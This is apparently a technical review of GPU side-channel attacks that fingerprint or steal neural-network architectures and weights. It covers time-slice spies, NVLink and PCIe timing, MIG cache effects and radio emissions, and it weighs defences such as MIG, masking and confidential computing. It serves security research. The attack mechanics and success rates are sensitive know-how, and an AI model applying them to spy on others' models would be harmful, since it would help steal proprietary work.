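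A victim kernel that runs longer than the limit produces two different readings. For example, the GPU splits a three-millisecond kernel into slices of about 2.1 and 0.9 milliseconds. The spy then measures either 4.8 or 3.6 milliseconds, depending on which slice interrupts the loop.

The spy probably times only about half of the victim's slices. It waits for one loop to finish before it starts the next, and in between it has no work queued, so the GPU can run a victim slice that the spy doesn't time. Each measurement also takes about three to five milliseconds, which limits the spy to a few hundred readings per second, compared with about 50,000 for the cable sensor from 2021.

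### Choosing among 20 networks

The main test used 20 image networks from PyTorch's standard example of training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Eight were VGG networks of four depths, with and without batch normalisation. Another eight were ResNets or close relatives, and four were versions of ShuffleNet V2, which is designed to need little computation.

Kim and colleagues first recorded each network while it trained on 4,000 randomly chosen photographs, and the recordings showed patterns that repeated throughout. For the ResNets, most readings were between 4.5 and 5 milliseconds. A full slice gives a reading of about 4.8 milliseconds, so these networks must have kept the GPU busy for most of their turns. VGG-13 produced longer runs of readings around 4.5 milliseconds than VGG-11, which has two fewer layers. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-13 produced extra readings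 between 3 and 4 milliseconds, which correspond to slices of 0.3 to 1.3 milliseconds.

The short slices probably occur when the GPU finishes its queued work before the CPU has sent more. Long kernels give the CPU time to send more work, while a series of short ones can leave the GPU idle. If so, the pattern depends on the computer as well as the network, and a slower CPU could change it.

The researchers trained an LSTM to recognise the networks from sequences of readings. They then recorded 50 more epochs for each network, where an epoch is one pass through the 4,000 photographs, and had the LSTM identify the network from each epoch separately. They did this once with the photographs used for profiling and once with different ones.

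| Card | F1, same photographs | F1, different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | 95.75% | 94.43% |
| Average | 94.80% | 94.00% |

Accuracy averaged 94.40% over both conditions, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time. As with *Leaky DNN*, a majority vote over several epochs should improve the accuracy.

The test with different photographs probably wasn't challenging, though Kim and colleagues describe it that way. The GPU does the same multiplications whatever a photograph shows, so new photographs should barely affect the timing. With 1,000 test recordings per card in each condition, the difference of 0.8 points could also be due to chance.

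The researchers give separate results for each card and report no test in which the profiling and attack used different cards, batch sizes or frameworks, which would have been harder. Xiao and colleagues found that a new framework or a card from another generation greatly reduced ModelSpy's accuracy. Such changes may also reduce accuracy here, because the framework and the card both affect how long kernels run and how quickly the CPU can supply them.

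The amount of profiling is also unclear. The paper describes 100 epochs for each of the 20 networks, with each epoch counting as one sample. That makes 2,000 samples, but the paper gives the total as 20,000 and later repeats it beside the figure of 100 samples per network. An attacker might therefore need either 100 or 1,000 recordings of each network. The test set figures are consistent, since 50 epochs for each of the 20 networks make the stated 1,000 samples.

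### What a slice doesn't reveal

In the attack that Kim and colleagues call "model recovery", the classifier only identifies which of 20 public architectures the victim chose. That could help an attacker craft adversarial examples, but it wouldn't expose a secret design.

Reconstructing an unseen network from the same readings would be much harder. A 1.3-millisecond slice might contain one convolution, or a 0.9-millisecond convolution followed by two shorter steps, and the spy would read 4.0 milliseconds either way. A long convolution that fills several slices is just as hard to distinguish from a series of short layers that keeps the GPU equally busy. Counters can sometimes separate such cases because they also show how much data the victim moves. A spy with only a clock would have to infer the layers from changes in the pattern over many training steps, which the researchers didn't try.

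The accuracy isn't remarkable for this kind of task either. *EZClone* and Horváth and colleagues' probe did slightly better with their own lists, though both used much more detailed information. Kim and colleagues say their main contribution is to show that GPU scheduling itself leaks information, and they don't claim to have built a more powerful attack. The test supports the claim about scheduling well, since the same method worked on three generations of cards.

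### When other programs are running

The main test had only the spy and the victim on the GPU. With a third program, the spy may have to wait for two turns, and it can only measure the total. Suppose the victim's slice lasts 0.5 milliseconds and the third program's lasts 0.3. Each interruption adds 0.2 milliseconds of overhead, so the reading is 2.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 3.7 milliseconds. The victim alone would give the same reading with a slice of one millisecond.

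Kim and colleagues tested this on the RTX 4090 by running one, two or three copies of a program from the Rodinia benchmarks in the background. The table shows the F1 score for each combination of background programs during profiling and during the attack. The victim trained on the same photographs used in profiling.

| Copies during profiling | One copy during attack | Two copies | Three copies |
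|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

When the number of copies matched, the average was 85.87%, about ten points below the result without background programs. When it didn't match, the average fell to 67.67%. The worst score, 50.16%, is about ten times the score expected from guessing, but an attacker relying on a single recording would often be wrong.

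An attacker can partly avoid a mismatch. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool shows ordinary users how many programs are active and how busy the GPU is, so the attacker could choose a classifier trained under similar conditions. Training one classifier on several levels of background activity might also help, as similar mixed training did for ModelSpy.

The background programs in this test were probably light. The researchers discarded readings above 5.3 milliseconds as outliers, and these made up only about 0.08% of the total. If the victim and one other program had both used full slices, the reading would have been about 7.1 milliseconds, so that must have happened very rarely. A second training job on the same GPU would often fill its slices, so it could obscure the victim much more than these benchmarks did.

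### How much the spy slows the victim

Every turn the spy takes delays the victim, but Kim and colleagues don't report by how much. Suppose the spy uses 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time for every two of the victim's slices. If each slice runs its full 2.1 milliseconds, the victim needs 6.7 milliseconds to do 4.2 milliseconds of work, about 1.6 times as long as it would without the spy. If each slice lasts only 0.5 milliseconds, the victim needs 3.5 milliseconds to do one millisecond of work, or 3.5 times as long. Switching overhead would increase both figures.

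*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that measured a large slowdown. The team adapted the published measuring code for an A100, a data-centre GPU, and used it to tell which of two known instructions a language model was following. Their program detected the model's activity when both ran on the same GPU or in the same MIG partition, but not from a neighbouring partition or another GPU.

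Probing without a break made the language model take a median of 4.71 times as long. Pausing for one millisecond between probes reduced this to 2.96 times, and pausing for five milliseconds reduced it to 1.52 times. The five-millisecond pause also made the attack nearly useless, cutting its accuracy from 97.9% to 58.3%, when guessing would give 50%.

These numbers may not apply to the training test. The language model ran as a series of small pieces of work, which probably made it give up the GPU often, and Fu and colleagues read the signal differently. Still, an owner who knows a training job's normal speed would easily notice even a 1.6-times slowdown, though on a busy shared GPU they might blame ordinary competition from other users.

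### Why MPS hides some programs and not others

The signal disappears when the spy and the victim are both CUDA programs that use MPS. Bakita and Anderson found that such programs share a single place in the GPU's list. When that place comes up, the GPU runs work from all of them at once, so it does not need to interrupt the spy to run the victim.

Kim and colleagues confirmed this by repeating their matrix-multiplication test with MPS enabled, and the stepped delays disappeared. A spy could still look for slowdowns caused by competition inside the chip, as the 2018 attack did, but an empty loop on one thread is poorly suited to detecting them.

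Graphics programs that use OpenGL, a standard interface for drawing images, can't use MPS. Each has its own place in the list, so the GPU still alternates between that program and the MPS group. When the researchers replaced the matrix program with the rotating square, the delays appeared at the same loop lengths as before.

They also used the attack to identify which of 200 popular websites a user was opening in Chrome. For example, the blinking text cursor on Google's home page produced a regular pattern, while video on TikTok's page kept the GPU busy throughout. Averaged over the three cards, the classifier chose the right site 92.11% of the time with the default settings and 93.56% with MPS enabled, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

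MPS should also fail to protect a CUDA program that doesn't use it. In one example from Bakita and Anderson, two programs that use MPS share one time slice, and a third that doesn't use it has its own. If the spy were one of the two and a training job were the third, the GPU would still have to switch between them. Kim and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

They tested the 20 networks only under ordinary time slicing. They think training rarely needs MPS because a large enough batch can fill the GPU on its own. If so, many training jobs on shared GPUs won't have the protection that MPS happens to give. Smaller inference jobs are more likely to use MPS.

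### Why a web page isn't enough

The attack would be far more dangerous if a web page could run it, because the attacker would only need to get the victim to open a link. Other researchers have already run GPU cache attacks from web pages, but Kim and colleagues consider their own attack impractical there for two reasons.

One is that the compiler would probably remove the empty loop. A compiler translates code for the GPU before it runs, and it removes any work that has no effect on the result. The researchers could switch this off when they compiled their own program, but on a web page the browser controls the compiler, and the page's code can't change that setting.

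The other reason is the lack of a suitable clock. Earlier browser attacks kept time with counters built from GPU threads, which pause exactly when this spy needs them. WebGPU, the interface that gives web pages access to the GPU, can provide timestamps, but not on every browser and computer. It also doesn't guarantee that the timestamps line up with the moments when the GPU switches programs.

An attacker might get around both problems, for instance with a loop whose result the page appears to need, but the researchers say a browser version would require new techniques. For now, the attacker has to run a native program on the victim's machine.

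## Defences, and the distance from these experiments to a data centre

Defences against spy programs do little against sensors, and vice versa. Most of these defences come from papers mainly about attacks, so few are supported by measurements.

### Exclusive use, and the links between GPUs

If the victim has a whole GPU to itself, a spy program can't share its time slices or cache, so neither the attack in *Leaky DNN* nor the time-slice attack works. But a service that keeps its GPU busy 30% of the time also pays for the other 70%. Exclusive use doesn't hinder an electromagnetic sensor, and may even help it, because no other program blurs the signal.

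The GPU still shares hardware outside the chip. Many servers join their GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) had a spy program time its own transfers over a link that the victim was also using. The spy's transfers took longer when the victim was sending data. The spy used these delays to distinguish 18 programs, ten of which were neural networks in training. The table shows the best F1 score in each test, with and without NVLink's performance counters.

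| GPUs the victim used | P100, timing only | P100, with counters | V100, timing only | V100, with counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The networks ranged from a simple multilayer perceptron to ResNet-50. The researchers identified models but did not reconstruct any, and they left the recovery of layer hyperparameters to future work.

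On these machines, each link joins one pair of GPUs, so a spy can compete for a link only by sending data between the same two GPUs as the victim. Giving the victim exclusive use of both GPUs would probably stop the timing attack.

It would not stop a second attack, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the spy and the victim separate virtual machines with two V100s each. The spy could no longer slow the victim's transfers, but the counters on its own GPU still reflected the traffic between the victim's GPUs. The spy used them to identify which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%. The researchers did not try this with neural networks. They also created both virtual machines on one server they had rented, so they did not show a leak between two real customers. The attack needs a driver that exposes the counters. The researchers left newer versions of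 NVLink to future work.

### Equal time slices

Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program time slices of the same fixed length, so that a spy always measures the same wait. They propose doing this with NVIDIA's plugin for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, but don't report testing it.

Giving every program the same maximum time slice doesn't stop the timing leak. The programs in the timing attack already had the same two-millisecond limit, and the leak came from slices that ended early. To remove the signal, the GPU would have to stay idle until the full slice was over. A victim with 0.5 milliseconds of work per slice would then leave the GPU idle for three-quarters of each slice. The victim's data would still displace the spy's from the cache, which is the effect *Leaky DNN* measured.

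Another suggestion is to change the limit when an attack seems to be under way. NVIDIA's software for its Tegra chips already has three limits for programs of different priority. But the researchers found the limit in roughly ten seconds, using about 1,000 timed loops, so an attacker could measure it again after a change. For this defence to work, a system would have to change the limit often and unpredictably.

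Existing attack detectors look for unusual numbers of events such as cache misses, but the spy's empty loop causes very few. A new detector might look for a program that keeps launching the same short, nearly idle kernel.

### Coarser timers and restricted monitoring

The time-slice spy needs a precise clock to measure its wait, so one possible defence is to round the clock's readings. The measured waits range from about 2.7 to 4.8 milliseconds, so rounding to the nearest 0.1 milliseconds would still leave more than 20 different values. Rounding to the nearest five milliseconds would make them all the same, but would make the clock useless for tuning short kernels. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker might switch to another clock. The CPU's clock would add an error of some microseconds, which would matter little when slices differ by hundreds of microseconds.

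Limiting how often a program can read the counters weakens the rendering attack on NVLink but does not stop it. With one reading per second, the spy's F1 score was still above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the counters completely, the spy estimated the traffic from its own transfer times and scored over 83%.

Ordinary monitoring tools can leak information too. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues read how busy a GPU's JPEG decoder was while the victim trained on photographs. A larger network spends longer on each photograph and so needs new ones less often. The decoder was busiest with AlexNet and least busy with ResNet-50. They gave no accuracy rate for identifying models this way. The attack worked under MPS. Equal time slices would not affect it, because the spy ran nothing on the GPU. To prevent it, an administrator would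 have to hide the decoder reading from other users.

### What crosses a MIG partition

After learning of the time-slice attack, NVIDIA said that such leaks are hard to remove without a large loss of performance. It advised users with very sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing. MIG should stop this attack, because programs in different partitions run on separate multiprocessors instead of taking turns on the same ones. The *PolicySniff* experiment supports this, since its probe detected nothing from a neighbouring partition on an A100. However, researchers have found leaks through other parts of the GPU.

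MIG partitions share the GPU's PCIe connection to the CPU. Miao and colleagues split an A100 into seven partitions and timed data transfers to one of them. The transfer time grew roughly in proportion to the number of partitions copying data.

In one experiment, a victim ran one of 12 known language models, with the weights moving between main memory and the GPU as needed. Each model moved its weights in a different pattern, so a spy in another partition could identify the model 93.75% of the time by reading the PCIe traffic every 20 milliseconds, compared with about 8% for guessing. A model that stays in GPU memory produces little such traffic once it has loaded, and most of the tested models could have stayed there. BERT-base, for example, has about 110 million weights and needs less than half a gigabyte. The result therefore applies mainly to models too large for their partition.

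Giving each partition a fixed share of the PCIe connection would close this leak, but with seven partitions, each would be limited to a seventh of the bandwidth even when the others were idle. The researchers discussed this defence but did not test it.

The other leak comes from the large cache, although MIG gives each partition its own section. Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars* (2026), confirmed that a program in one partition can't push another partition's data out of the cache. But they found a different effect caused by memory barriers, which make the GPU complete earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. On the H100, launching a kernel triggers barriers that slightly delay a certain type of memory read in every partition. In the published traces, these reads normally took around 1,570 clock cycles, and up to about 20 more when a victim was launching kernels.

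A spy can therefore see roughly when its neighbour launches kernels. From three-second recordings, a classifier identified which of 20 known language models the neighbour was running, with an average F1 score of 94.28%. When GPT-Neo 1.3B produced answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the spy also inferred the exact token count 97.4% of the time.

This attack did not recover an architecture either. GPT-Neo launched about 19,000 kernels over three seconds to answer one prompt. That averages more than one launch per 0.2-millisecond reading, so the spy saw the overall rhythm but not every kernel.

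The leak also appeared on the H200, and changing the driver made no difference. On the older A30 and A100, kernel launches don't trigger these barriers, so the attack failed. Other programs on the GPU also trigger barriers, which add noise. When two programs each launched 3,000 kernels a second, a sender in one partition could pass only half as much information to a receiver in another. Gu and colleagues don't report how much this noise affects how accurately the attack identifies models.

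The researchers suggest running a second program that issues barriers at random, which would take up a partition, or merging kernels so that an attacker sees fewer launches, but they tested neither defence. They also describe an earlier attack on the cache that stores address translations, which MIG did not partition on Ampere GPUs. That attack could identify image networks only while they were loading, and NVIDIA says it has closed the leak on Hopper.

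### Disguised layers and dummy work

An owner can make the signal misleading instead of hiding it. Suppose the toy network's second convolution has 32 filters, and the owner adds 16 filters whose weights are all zero. The next layer ignores their output, so the network gives the same answers, but an attacker who correctly reads the trace finds 48 filters. Adding the filters increases the number of multiplications in that layer by 50%.

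*NeurObfuscator*, a tool that Li, He and colleagues published in 2021, automates this. It can widen layers, split them into branches, or change which steps the software fuses, and it searches for the combination that misleads an attacker most within a limit on running time. It made a ResNet-18's apparent layer sequence differ from the true one by 44 layers while adding 2% to the running time. In another test, it made a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93, also adding 2%.

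An attacker who has the tool used to disguise a network's architecture can learn to undo the disguise. In *NeuroUnlock* (2022), Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of original and disguised architectures, and used it to recover the originals from GPU traces. Random changes made this harder but didn't prevent it. Disguising the architecture also doesn't hide the weights the GPU is multiplying.

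Dummy workloads have a similar weakness if they are predictable. Background work defeated the cable attack, whose classifier had trained only on clean traces. It weakened the time-slice attack much less once that attack's classifier had trained with the same programs running. Dummy work should therefore vary in ways that an attacker can't reproduce. It is also expensive, since a service that gives up half of each GPU needs twice as many GPUs.

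### Shielding and jamming

A metal enclosure weakens radio signals before they reach the antenna. In the far field, a shield that cuts the field strength to a tenth also cuts the antenna's range to a tenth, which would reduce ModelSpy's range from six metres to 60 centimetres. An ordinary computer case blocks much less than this, because radio waves escape through its seams and cable openings. Server rooms can use better enclosures, but these cost more and make cooling and maintenance harder.

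Thin metal shielding is much less effective against the slowly changing field around a power cable. An attacker who can open the enclosure can put the sensor inside it. Shielding also does nothing against a spy program.

A transmitter could instead mask the GPU's emissions with radio noise. That may interfere with nearby equipment, and many countries ban deliberate jamming. If the transmitter is some distance from the GPU, a directional antenna may also separate their signals.

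### Masking and shuffling against weight recovery

Masking, which some ciphers use, can also protect weights. If the weight is 5, the GPU might draw the random number 9 and store the weight as 9 and −4. For an input of 3, it computes

$$3\times 9 + 3\times(-4) = 27 - 12 = 15$$

which is the same as $3\times 5$. The GPU draws a new random number for every run.

Noise on a GPU is a much bigger problem for an attacker who has to combine readings from both multiplications. The number of traces needed grows in proportion to $1/\rho^2$ without masking and roughly $1/\rho^4$ with two-part masking, where $\rho$ is the correlation between prediction and signal. If $\rho$ is 0.01, the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many traces with masking. An attack that took 300,000 traces would then need three billion, or nearly three years of recording at three million a day.

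Masking also requires the GPU to do at least twice as many multiplications and draw a fresh random number for every weight in every run. The two parts have to stay separate through ReLU, which is difficult because ReLU depends on whether their sum is negative. Rounding prevents floating-point parts from cancelling exactly, so masking suits whole-number weights better.

Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. If each multiplication is equally likely to happen at any of 16 moments, the correlation at each moment falls to a sixteenth of its original value, and the attacker needs 256 times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the readings from all 16 moments, the increase is only 16-fold. *Kraken*'s average of 100,000 traces would then become 1.6 million, which takes about half a day to record. Shuffling alone is therefore a weak defence, and it could slow the GPU considerably,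 because fast matrix code reads memory in a carefully chosen order.

These figures for masking and shuffling come from general theory, not from tests on a GPU. Both techniques leave the order and size of the layers visible.

### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing protects a program from the owner of the computer it runs on. The program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the host computer can't read. Before using the GPU, the virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, and the two then encrypt the data they exchange. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this and which attacks it aims to stop.

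The protection is meant to cover "basic physical attacks", such as reading data from the PCIe connection, so it should stop an attack like *Hermes*. It also disables the performance counters, except in a special mode for developers. "Sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope, but the paper doesn't define the term. It probably includes using a magnetic probe or a radio antenna. The paper's section on side-channel attacks covers the server's remote-management chip and a debugging port, which could give an attacker access to the GPU, but not emissions from the GPU's own calculations.

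As of August 2025, NVIDIA supported confidential computing only for virtual machines that have one or more whole GPUs to themselves. Such a virtual machine is therefore protected from a spy in another virtual machine as much by having exclusive use of the GPU as by encryption. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) had also listed the use of part of a GPU. Gu and colleagues could not test confidential computing together with MIG because NVIDIA had not released the driver for it. The combination needs testing because NVIDIA designed the H100's version of MIG to support it, and that is the version in which kernel launches leak.

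In multi-GPU servers, protection depends on the GPU generation. Hopper GPUs send data over NVLink unencrypted, but all eight in the server belong to the same virtual machine. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Encryption normally hides the content of traffic but not its timing or volume, which are all that *NVBleed* used.

Outsiders can check only part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together incomplete documentation, because the driver module is the only component with public source code. The researchers offered informed guesses about the parts they could not test. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

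### How large models run in 2026

Companies serve large models under very different conditions from those in the experiments. The table lists the closest test for each condition.

| Condition | Closest experiment | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Many GPUs per model | Zhang and colleagues identified small networks on up to eight GPUs | Reconstructing a model split across GPUs |
| Batches of mixed requests | *Kraken* used copies of one input; Gu and colleagues used one request at a time | Reading layers or weights while different requests run together |
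| Fused operations | ModelSpy learned labels for some fused steps | The heavily fused kernels of large language models |
| Low-precision numbers | Researchers recovered eight-bit whole-number weights on small boards | Eight-bit and four-bit floating-point weights on a data-centre GPU |
| Racks full of GPUs | An antenna distinguished two graphics cards by when their memory clocks switched | Reading the layers of one GPU among dozens |
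| Guarded buildings | ModelSpy worked through single walls at short range | An attack from outside a data centre |
| GPUs rented whole | Zhang and colleagues identified rendered characters across virtual machines | Identifying a neural network that belongs to another customer |
| Shared GPUs | Kim and colleagues and Gu and colleagues identified known models | The same attacks on a commercial cloud with real customers |

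Splitting a model across GPUs changes what an attacker can learn from each one. If eight GPUs share a layer that is 8,192 numbers wide, each may compute only 1,024 of them. An attacker who records one GPU would not be able to work out the full width without knowing how the owner divided the model. But the GPUs regularly stop to exchange results, and these pauses could help the attacker find where layers begin and end.

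The signal from a mixed batch keeps changing as requests join and leave. When several prompts run together, Gu and colleagues expect a spy to see the lengths of the answers but not which answer belongs to which prompt. Batching would hinder an attack on weights more, because the attacker has to know the input behind every trace.

Lower precision can help or hinder the attacker. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so it is easy to guess on its own. But if one instruction multiplies 16 of these weights by their inputs and adds up the products, there are $2^{64}$ possible combinations of weights, compared with $2^{32}$ for an instruction that uses four eight-bit weights.

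A radio attack on a rack would be hard because the target's signal would mix with those of the other GPUs. Some of NVIDIA's racks hold 72 GPUs, and if all of them radiate equally and run unrelated work, the target provides about 1.4% of the power that reaches the antenna. ModelSpy's results come from consumer cards, whose memory chips sit beside the GPU on the circuit board. The H100 has its memory in the same package as the GPU, and the shorter connections probably radiate less. Nobody has published a layer-by-layer reconstruction from the radio signal of a GPU with this design.

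Stealing the weights of a large model is even less practical, because the analysis alone could take one graphics card about 22,000 years for a model with seven billion weights.

### Edge devices, offices and research clusters

Edge devices such as drones and cameras are the most exposed to weight theft, because the attacker may own the device. Exclusive use of the GPU and a guarded building don't help in that case. Once the manufacturer has stopped buyers from simply copying the model out of storage, masking the weights or making it harder to place a probe near the chip may be worthwhile.

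The radio experiments resemble an office much more than a data centre. Developers may train an unpublished architecture on one consumer card, in an ordinary case, a few metres from a public corridor. Training also uses large batches, which give a clear signal. Moving the computer to an inner room is cheap and could put it out of ModelSpy's range, though a better antenna would extend that range.

Shared research clusters are the most likely place for a spy program because many people have accounts, jobs may take turns on one GPU, and every user may be able to read the performance counters. Giving each job a whole GPU or its own MIG partition would stop the time-slice attack, and keeping ordinary users from reading the counters would stop the older attacks.

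On such a cluster, however, a spy may have an easier way to learn everything the time-slice attack reveals. PyTorch's ImageNet example, which Kim and colleagues used for their victims, takes the architecture's name as a command-line option. Linux lets users see each other's command lines unless an administrator has hidden them, so a spy could list the running programs and read the name.
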